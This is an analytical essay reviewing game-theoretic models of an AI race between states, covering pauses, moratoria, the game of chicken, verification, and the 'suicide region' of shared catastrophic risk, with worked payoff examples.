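
*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes that possibility central to its model of superintelligence, in which two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − V, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. V is the winner's advantage (W in the paper). V ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

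The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner's system causes no catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The evidence for 15 per cent is rather loose. Roussel and colleagues point out that between 38 and 51 per cent of surveyed researchers put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10 per cent or more, but the share of researchers who hold this view doesn't measure the probability of disaster. Still, 15 per cent is close to the mean of 16.2 per cent that Kauk reported for a similar question.

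Racing also gives a state a speed boost of b = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty. When σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, a lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time. The pausing state wins the other 18 per cent without any risk of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. In both formulas, p is the state's chance of losing when the two sides make the same choice. A state will keep a mutual pause if

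C ≥ [V / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × p − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sV / (1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × p − 1.

For two equal states, p is 0.5. If V is 1, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The payoffs at three values of C show what happens on either side of these thresholds.

| Outcome for a state | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone race | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
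| Mutual pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mutual race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Pausing while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 5 they are in an assurance game. At C = 10 pausing is better whatever the rival does, though only slightly if the rival is racing.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds":

- Preemption, in which a mutual race is the only stable outcome. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
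- Trust, their name for the assurance game.
- Safe Harmony, in which both states find it rational to pause.
- Subversion, in which the more capable state, the frontrunner, pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Subversion can occur only in an unequal race. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and the other values stay the same. Once C passes about 1.4, the frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and racing would add a risk of catastrophe. The laggard will keep a mutual pause only if C is above about 3.6. At C = 2, the frontrunner therefore pauses and the laggard races, whereas two equal states could have sustained a mutual pause. At C = 5, the unequal states have no assurance problem, because the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard's best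 reply is to pause too. A mutual pause is then the only equilibrium.

The other assumptions matter just as much. If V falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so in practice σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Doubling σ makes racing less useful because it cuts a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to 68 per cent.

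Making racing more dangerous makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but it also gives a state that pauses alone much more reason to join the race. If the chance of catastrophe from a racing winner doubles to 30 per cent, the first threshold falls to 0.6 but the second rises to 21.3. The second rises because, in the model, a state that takes twice the risk also gets twice the speed boost, which leaves a rival that pauses alone with almost no chance of winning.

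Roussel and colleagues call pausing a moratorium and a temporary halt, but the states that pause in their model are still competing. If both pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted. If a state that paused gave up any chance of winning, and a world without superintelligence was worth no more than a safe loss, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 5.7, the break-even ratio for a 15 per cent risk, and the second would disappear. Their results are therefore better evidence for slow, careful development than for a ban.

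### When the race lasts for years

In all these games, each state chooses once, but real governments can change pace from year to year and react to their rivals. Abraham and colleagues extend their model so that the countries choose a pace in every round. Each round has a fixed chance of producing AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI.

Those returns can make a pact harder to keep. In the earlier example, with a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. If each country must choose one pace for the whole race and a lone accelerator earns an extra 0.5 in each of those rounds, it gains another 4.5 on average from cheating, and c has to exceed 6.9 instead of 2.4 for the pact to hold. Abraham and colleagues stress the opposite case, in which the baseline pace earns more before AGI arrives.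 But a company that releases a better model this year can usually sell it this year, so the higher threshold seems at least as relevant.

Cooperation becomes easier if countries can punish cheating. Under a grim trigger strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose each country earns 1 per round while both stay at baseline, 0.5 while both accelerate, and 1.5 while it accelerates alone. Let c be 1, which is low enough to make the original game a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the pact is worth 15 to each country. Accelerating alone until AGI arrives would be worth 20.9, so without punishment both would cheat. If the rival starts accelerating in the next round, cheating is worth only 10.6, so the pact holds.

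The pact holds because AGI probably won't arrive before the punishment does. If each round had an even chance of producing AGI, keeping the pact would be worth 7 and cheating 7.2, so the pact would narrowly fail. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Nobody can punish a country that has already built AGI, so as AGI gets closer, inspectors have to work faster to provide the same deterrent.

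Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and destabilising "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs all make the competition worse. Root then adds existential and systemic risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which accumulate over time. Of these changes to the model, only the accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation, in the form of an effort to stop the technology spreading.

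Even when no single step is very dangerous, the accumulated risk can change whether a state should race. Suppose a lone race takes five rounds, each with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 per cent, slightly above the break-even risk of 9.1 per cent in the running example, so a state should not start. But if it starts anyway and survives the first round, the remaining risk is only 7.8 per cent, and finishing is now the better choice. States therefore have the most reason to cooperate early. A pact that would have been stable at the beginning may no longer be stable once one of them is close to AGI.

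### The same numbers can give different games

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from how they define not racing. To compare them, suppose a safe win is worth 10 and a safe loss 0, and that a hurried project has a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe while a careful one has none. If mutual restraint means that nobody builds, each state gets 0 and a lone racer is sure to win. In the other two cases, a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time.

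| What not racing means | Value of mutual restraint | Game if a catastrophe is worth −30 | Game if it is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds (the running example; Katzke and Futerman) | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| Somebody builds slowly (Abraham and colleagues) | 5 | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| A pausing state may still win safely (Roussel and colleagues) | 5 | Assurance game | Harmony |

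With a catastrophe valued at −30, racing alone is worth about the same in each case: 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3. A state that would otherwise go without AGI races, because racing is worth 4.0 to it and not racing is worth 0. States that could build AGI slowly would rather keep the pact, because it gives them an even chance of a safe win, and that chance is worth 5.

With a catastrophe valued at −100, the two models differ on a state's best response to a rival that races. In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is better (−10, against −13.2 for holding back) because the shared cost falls on the state either way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing is slightly better (−10.4, against −10.8 for racing) because there is no catastrophe if the careful project finishes first.

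Two officials could therefore agree on the probability and size of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a pact would hold, if one is imagining a ban and the other a slower race with better safety work. The slower race looks attractive largely because the careful project is assumed to carry no risk. If it carried a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe worth −100, mutual restraint would be worth −0.25 instead of 5, slightly worse than never building AGI. Nobody has yet shown that care alone would reduce the risk to zero, so the bottom two rows of the table are optimistic.

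Root's work is harder to place in this comparison because the uncooperative policy it starts from is sabotage of a rival's projects, which a state can give up without slowing down its own.

### How sure must a state be that its rival will hold back?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In an assurance game, that confidence decides the outcome, because mutual racing is an equilibrium as well as mutual restraint. It would be unnecessary in a harmony game, where restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

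The higher the risk, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. In the running example, at a risk of 10 per cent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that its rival will. The threshold falls to 48 per cent at a risk of 15 per cent, and to 32 per cent at 20 per cent. Just above the break-even risk, a pact is therefore stable in theory, but each state must be nearly certain that the other will comply. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the required confidence falls as the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one widens. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

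The suggestion that two states could establish trust simply by showing each other that they are rational goes too far. In an assurance game, a rational state races if it expects its rival to race, and the rival may expect the same of it. A state that knows its rival is rational still doesn't know which equilibrium the rival expects or how dangerous the rival thinks AGI is. In the running example, a rational government that puts the risk at 5 per cent would still cheat.

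Monitoring can help with both problems if it gives a state time to respond. Suppose each side has an 80 per cent chance of catching the other early enough to restart its own project and restore an even race. At a risk of 15 per cent, a state that holds back while its rival cheats can then expect −13.64 instead of −18.4. A cheat can expect −11.26 instead of −6.5, because it will probably end up in a mutual race. A state then needs to be only about 10 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, down from 48 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, cheating would be worth −0.82, compared with 0 for mutual restraint, so the same monitoring would also make a pact stable where there would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

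A promise without monitoring would do much less. Katzke and Futerman describe commitment devices, such as public pledges that embarrass a government if it breaks them, but doubt that any realistic one could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They are more hopeful about inspection, but they discuss work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. A state may therefore prefer an expensive arms race to inspection by its rival.

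Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be smaller for superintelligence than for AI in general. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and governments could keep those apart from the computers that run military AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. The separation already looks doubtful, because companies use the same data centres to train models for ordinary customers and to pursue more capable systems. An inspector might easily find the data centre but be unable to tell whether the work inside breaks the agreement.

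In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint with assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Resilience could be particularly useful in an assurance game, because a state that could withstand a rival's sudden advance would lose less by wrongly trusting it. That state would therefore need less confidence in the rival's restraint before holding back itself. If losing safely were worth 0 instead of −4 in the running example, the confidence needed at a risk of 15 per cent would fall from 48 to 40 per cent.

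Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would narrow the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. A state that is 90 per cent sure a single rival will hold back would be only 66 per cent sure that four such rivals all will, if it treats their decisions as independent.

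## When does the risk produce a game of chicken?

In the running example so far, two racing states have been no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one state building AGI alone. But a race could well be more dangerous, because each side has a reason to skip safety work to get ahead. If the extra danger is large enough, each state would prefer to race if its rival yields, but to yield if its rival races. This is a game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

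### A safe enough lone race and a much more dangerous mutual race

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent when one state races alone and 20 per cent when both race. A state's payoff is then 4.5 if it races alone, 0 if neither races, −8.8 if only its rival races, and −17.6 if both race. This is a game of chicken, because each state does better by racing if its rival holds back and by holding back if its rival races. Other pairs of risks can produce other games.

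| Risk in a lone race | Risk in a mutual race | Lone race | Mutual restraint | Yielding | Mutual race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.5 | 0 | −8.8 | −7.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 4.5 | 0 | −8.8 | −17.6 | Chicken |
| 12% | 15% | −3.2 | 0 | −15.5 | −12.5 | Assurance game |
| 12% | 30% | −3.2 | 0 | −15.5 | −27.9 | Harmony |

The race can be a game of chicken only if the risk in a lone race is below the break-even risk of 9.1 per cent. If the lone-race risk is 12 per cent, nobody wants to race alone, so a very dangerous mutual race produces a game of harmony instead.

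The risk in a mutual race has to be high enough to make yielding the better reply to a rival that races. In the example, a state that joins the race swaps certain defeat for an even chance of winning, a gain of 7 if nothing goes wrong. At a risk of r, a mutual race is worth 3 − 103r to each side, which falls below the −8.8 from yielding once r passes about 11.5 per cent. If both states finished their systems and each system independently carried a 5 per cent risk, the combined risk would be only 9.75 per cent, so haste would have to add to it.

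A state that dreads losing will tolerate far more risk before it yields. If losing safely to the rival were worth −50 instead of −4, yielding to a racing rival would be better only if the risk from both racing exceeded about 41 per cent.

For the race to be a game of chicken, yielding must also make the rival slow down. The payoff of −8.8 for yielding depends on the rival bringing its risk back to 5 per cent. If the rival kept rushing, at a risk of 20 per cent, yielding would be worth −23.2 and the other state would do better to stay in the race. So a state that drops out needs its rival to notice, believe that it has really stopped, and spend the extra time on safety.

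### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could push developers into taking such risks. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

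A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. So if μ is 1 and the most skilled team takes every precaution, the least skilled team could match its score by taking none.

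The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the team also makes its own AI more likely to fail by x, which matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

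safety = μ / (enmity × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 will therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. A team with no rivals has nobody to beat and takes every precaution, so its risk is zero.

The formulas in the paper give these risks when the teams know more:

| Setting | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
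|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity or making skill more important reduces the risk in every column. The teams are safest when they know nobody's skill, including their own. When each knows only its own skill, the weaker teams cut corners to compensate. When everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough that the runner-up cannot gain by undercutting it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by its enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and a team with a lead of 1 runs none.

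Adding teams occasionally lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take chances. In most settings, though, more teams mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging projects to merge. They also suggested building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

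An enmity of 1 is extreme, because it means that losing is as bad as a disaster. In the running example, a safe loss is worth 0.87 on a scale where a catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1, so the enmity is only 0.13. If two such states know each other's skill and μ is 1, the model gives a 12.2 per cent risk of disaster. A lone project is perfectly safe in this model, so yielding to a rival is better than racing once the risk in a mutual race passes 6.8 per cent. The states are therefore in a game of chicken. If μ is 2, the risk falls to 6.2 per cent and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

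Rivalry alone can produce a game of chicken, even between states that consider a catastrophe far worse than defeat. But this result depends on an assumed trade-off between speed and safety that nobody has measured for AGI. A real project could cause a catastrophe despite taking every precaution, or avoid one by luck after taking none.

### What rivals learn about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, which matters more or less depending on the race's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 98 per cent chance when it is 20. More decisive races are usually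 more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Openness about who is ahead could therefore make the race more dangerous if AGI comes mainly from enlarging today's systems, but it would probably help if AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

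The main historical example is the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, privately urged the government to delay while the scientists did more calculations and tests on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The project went ahead partly because the Americans did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Better information might have ended this race, because Germany was far behind.

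Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more the loser's conduct affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side's precautions slow only that side, while both sides share the safety benefit.

### Which side yields?

In a game of chicken between equals, the payoffs don't determine who gives way. Real rivals are rarely equal, and a state that is behind gets less from staying in the race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent in a lone race and 10 per cent in a mutual race. Two equal states would both race. But if one state had only a 30 per cent chance of winning, the leader would race whatever the laggard did. The laggard's expected payoff would be −9.8 from racing and −8.8 from yielding, so it would drop out, and the risk would be 5 per cent instead of 10.

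Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is closer behind, it gambles by cutting corners on safety. Catching up then reduces the shared danger, because the laggard no longer has to gamble to have a chance of winning. In the running example, the laggard also gambles when losing safely is worth −50. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, it gets −38.8 from racing and −52.5 from yielding. It would drop out only if its chance of winning were below about 5 per cent.

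A large American lead may persuade China to give up the race, or it may make China reckless, depending on how bad its leaders think an American victory would be. Promises about how the winner would treat the loser could therefore do as much as a longer lead to persuade the country that is behind to give up.

Stafford and colleagues also warn that making the most dangerous technologies safer can backfire if states were avoiding them because of the danger. In a game of chicken where the risk is 5 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do, one state yields and the world faces a 5 per cent risk. If researchers then halve the risk of a mutual race but do nothing for a lone project, yielding is no longer worthwhile, so both states race and the risk rises to 10 per cent.

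Beliefs about the risk can also decide which state yields. Suppose the two states are equal and agree that a lone race carries a 5 per cent risk, but one puts the risk of a mutual race at 20 per cent and the other at 10. The optimist will race whatever the other does, and the pessimist, if it knows this, will yield, so the government less worried about racing would end up with AGI.

### A reward for looking reckless

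Chicken has two equilibria in which one side yields. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* points out that it also has a third, in which both sides choose at random and may crash. With risks of 5 and 20 per cent, each state races with a probability of 34 per cent in this third equilibrium, and both race about 11 per cent of the time.

The same figure of 34 per cent applies when a state is unsure what its rival will do. The state should race if it thinks the rival is less than 34 per cent likely to race, and hold back otherwise. Evidence that the rival will hold back is therefore a reason to race, whereas in an assurance game it would be a reason to hold back too.

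Political scientists have long used chicken to study international crises, and Glenn Snyder reviewed the uses of chicken and the prisoner's dilemma in a 1971 article. Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up its own freedom to retreat, provided the other side sees it do so. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve. A government could similarly commit itself by signing data centre contracts that it cannot cancel, or by staking its leader's reputation on finishing first. If both governments do this before either notices the other's move, they are committed to the outcome both most wanted to avoid.

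In a game of chicken, a government that publishes a high estimate of the danger, or publicly stops a training run after a warning sign, gives its rival reason to expect it to yield. It may therefore prefer to sound confident and keep its worries private. In an assurance game, a government would want to be open about the danger, because this could help reassure its rival. Diplomats who are unsure which game they are in cannot know whether showing caution will slow the race or speed it up.

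An agreement is also harder to enforce. In the earlier monitoring example, a state that caught its rival cheating restarted its own project, and the prospect of an even race deterred cheating. That threat isn't credible in chicken. Once the rival is racing, restarting is worth −17.6 and yielding is worth −8.8, so the injured state would rather yield. The states would need another penalty, such as economic sanctions, that the injured state would still be willing to impose and that would lower the cheat's payoff by more than the 4.5 it gains by cheating.

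### Is chicken likely?

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), the early essay that compared several of these games, gives a numerical example of chicken but expects the game to be rare. In the example, two states have each developed a superintelligence but not released it, and they do not know whether it will be beneficial or harmful. They make their choice in an instant, whereas states that are still developing a technology can coordinate throughout the process.

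Those opportunities do help states find out who is ahead, so the weaker one can stop before it has spent much. But more time does not change how a state ranks the outcomes. Drivers in a real game of chicken can swerve at any moment until they collide, and each keeps going because the other may swerve first. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which the essay gives as an example of chicken, lasted 13 days and left plenty of time for messages. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in chicken, so the essay is too hopeful when it says that a rational actor should expect to cooperate.

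A better reason to doubt that chicken will be common is that its two conditions are hard to meet together. AGI has to be safe enough for a lone state to want it, but rivalry has to make it much more dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with their chosen values, a state would race against a pausing rival only if the harm from a catastrophe, C, were below 1.6, and would pause against a racing rival only if C were above 8.9. Two equal states could therefore never be in a game of chicken under those values.

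Changing the values does not produce a game of chicken. At a safety level of 0.85, the thresholds fall in the right order for chicken only if a lone racer has at most a 54 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that pauses, which means racing gives almost no advantage. But the lower limit for a mutual pause is then below zero, so a state would refuse to race alone however mild the catastrophe was.

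In this model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever its rival does. If only one of two equal states races, the overall risk is about 12 per cent, because the careful state sometimes wins. If both race, it rises to 15 per cent, which is too small an increase to make either state yield. Armstrong and colleagues get a larger increase because their teams choose how many precautions to drop, and a team without rivals drops none.

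A state left racing alone would probably fall somewhere between these two models. It might slow down once its foreign rival dropped out, but if several of its own companies were competing to build AGI, they would still have a reason to hurry. The rival would then have given up its chance of winning without making the world much safer, and a government that foresaw this would be less willing to drop out.

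## Does a catastrophe that everyone shares still deter anyone?

In a game of chicken, a state yields because joining the race would make a catastrophe more likely. If the risk were the same whether it joined or not, the state would lose by yielding and be no safer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses this point to argue that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody. On this view, states will deploy AGI even when they expect to end up worse off, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do so.

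### The suicide region

Tan models two states that are close to AGI. The first to deploy it becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. V is the value of AGI that works as intended, I is the cost of building it, and S is the share of V that goes to the follower. The chance that the system is aligned is p, so 1 − p is the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

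- leader: (1 − S) × pV − (1 − p) × D − I
- follower: S × pV − (1 − p) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

(1 − 2S) × pV − I.

The catastrophe term cancels out because the follower suffers exactly as much as the leader if the system goes wrong. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose second place earns nothing, so S is 0. Leading then beats following when V is above I/p. But a state gains from deploying AGI, compared with nobody deploying it, only when V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p. If I is 1, p is 0.9 and D is 100, the two thresholds are 1.1 and 12.2. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. At a V of 5, for example, the leader can expect −6.5 and the follower −10, so each state would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both would be better off if neither did.

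The region's width is the upper threshold minus the lower one, or 11.1 in the example. If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 112.2 while the lower one stays at 1.1. The subtraction in Tan's Proposition 3 is reversed, which gives the width the wrong sign, but the conclusion that the region grows with D is correct.

The probability of catastrophe still affects the decision. If p falls to 0.5, the lower threshold rises from 1.1 to 2, because a leader is less likely to collect the prize. In a shorter version of the argument for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that the rational move is to ignore the risk. The formula supports only the narrower claim that states ignore how bad the catastrophe would be but still care how likely it is.

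Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire has a payoff of about 0 because the threat of retaliation stops its rival from firing. A first strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, where p is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. D remains in the formula, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less tempting. With AGI, Tan argues, a follower cannot retaliate against a leader whose system works, and it also suffers the consequences if the system fails.

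The nuclear formula is the same as the one for the upper edge of the suicide region. The only difference between the two cases is that when a state waits, its rival also waits in the nuclear case but deploys in the AGI case. Tan assumes this difference rather than deriving it from the payoffs.

### A race that has started and a race that need not start

The catastrophe term cancels in the running example too. If a rival is already racing and the risk is the same either way, joining the race is worth 3(1 − q) − qD and holding back is worth −4(1 − q) − qD. Joining is therefore better by 7(1 − q), whatever the value of D. At a risk of 15 per cent, the advantage is 5.95 whether D is 100 or 1 million. If the rival is holding back, however, a large enough D makes holding back the better choice.

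An assurance game has both features. Tan describes the equilibrium in which both sides race, while Katzke and Futerman and others describe the one in which neither does. Tan leaves out the payoff for both states waiting, and adding it gives the model both equilibria. The table sets that payoff at 0, keeps I at 1, p at 0.9 and D at 100, and gives each state an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

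| Value of AGI, V | Deploying alone | Both wait | Both try to deploy | Waiting while the rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.1 | 0 | −10.05 | −10 | Harmony |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0 | −8.25 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0 | −3.75 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 16 | 0 | 3 | −10 | Deadlock |

The suicide region, from 1.1 to 12.2, is exactly the range in which the states are in an assurance game. Between 12.2 and 23.3 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 23.3 they are in deadlock. Tan's separate formula for the point at which deployment benefits the two states jointly also gives 23.3 here. A state that counts only its own losses would deploy alone from 12.2, which is too early for their joint benefit because its rival would also lose 100 in a catastrophe.

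A larger D therefore widens the range in which rational states might deploy at a loss, as Tan says, but it does so by turning prisoner's dilemmas into assurance games, where mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. At a V of 15, two states can keep a pact without penalties if they fear a loss of 1,000, but not if they fear a loss of 100.

Tan argues that the assurance result in Abraham and colleagues' model applies before a race begins, when states can still choose whether to cooperate. In Tan's model the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That reconciles the two models, but a rival that is accelerating now might still choose not to deploy. Both states in the table could be developing AGI at full speed, and each could still prefer to stop short of deployment if the other did.

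### Will the rival build it anyway?

The same assumption appears in public debate as the claim that if we don't build AGI, they will. "They" may be China, but *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people also say this about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter Ash, whose argument the post disputes, wrote that "there is no pause button" and that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

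*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that states value relative capability over absolute safety, since defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. A state that pauses to improve safety then becomes less secure if its opponent keeps going, so both cut alignment work to the minimum. In this version, the catastrophe deters little because states give it little weight from the start, not because it cancels out. Anyone who thinks states do or should put survival first can therefore reject the conclusion along with the assumption.

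Tan's result depends on a very strong claim about the rival. At a V of 5, a state that can still get in first loses 6.5 by deploying. If it waits, it loses 10 if the rival deploys and nothing if the rival doesn't, so it should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 65 per cent likely to do so. If D is 1,000, it loses 96.5 by deploying and 100 if the rival beats it, so it needs to be more than 96.5 per cent sure. A worse catastrophe therefore raises the certainty a state needs before deploying, and the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only to a state that is certain about its rival.

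That probability also has to describe what the rival would do if the state held back, which may be quite different from what it is doing now. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent likely to deploy at present, but would be only 50 per cent likely if it saw the state stop. Waiting would then be worth −5, better than the −6.5 from deploying. A government that used the 90 per cent figure would value waiting at −9 and deploy by mistake.

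The main point of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing is that a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary to avoid domination, and makes the rival more likely to conclude, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. The claim that a race is inevitable could therefore be self-fulfilling. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish a rival that is racing out of fear from one that would race regardless, because both would be hiring researchers and building data centres.

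They argued that a race was not already inevitable, noting that governments were investing relatively little in advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it was pursuing an AGI race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) likewise argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. They note that President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office, then ordered officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. A Chinese official could reasonably read those measures as signs of a race, whatever their purpose.

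None of this proves that American restraint would bring Chinese restraint. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or thought AGI was safe, might take advantage of a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would respond to such a rival with deterrence or enforceable agreements, though they are unsure deterrence is wise, because attacks on data centres could escalate.

A better reason to expect a rival to deploy is that AGI may become more valuable over time. Suppose both states know that V will rise steadily from 5 to 15 while the risk stays the same. Once V passes 12.2, each will deploy even if the other would wait. Just before that point, each would rather accept a small loss by going first than lose 10 by coming second. Each can foresee this, so each has a reason to move earlier still. The pact unravels all the way back to 1.1, where leading and following are equally good. Older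 models of preemption, which Tan builds on, work similarly. To stop the unravelling, states would need penalties that will still hold when deployment becomes profitable, or safety research that improves p before then.

A shared catastrophe can deter both racers if each can see the other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good, where a disaster would destroy both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each sees the other's decision immediately, neither advances past that point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has nobody left to race against. The result depends on firms being unable to restart, whereas a state could end a pause at any time.

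The same paper considers a rival that might never stop. Its example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each period of development. If news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium when each firm thinks the other is less than about 9 per cent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once is also an equilibrium. Even a fairly strong suspicion that the rival is reckless therefore need not lead to a race, although with a less dangerous technology each firm would have to think the other more likely to be rational.

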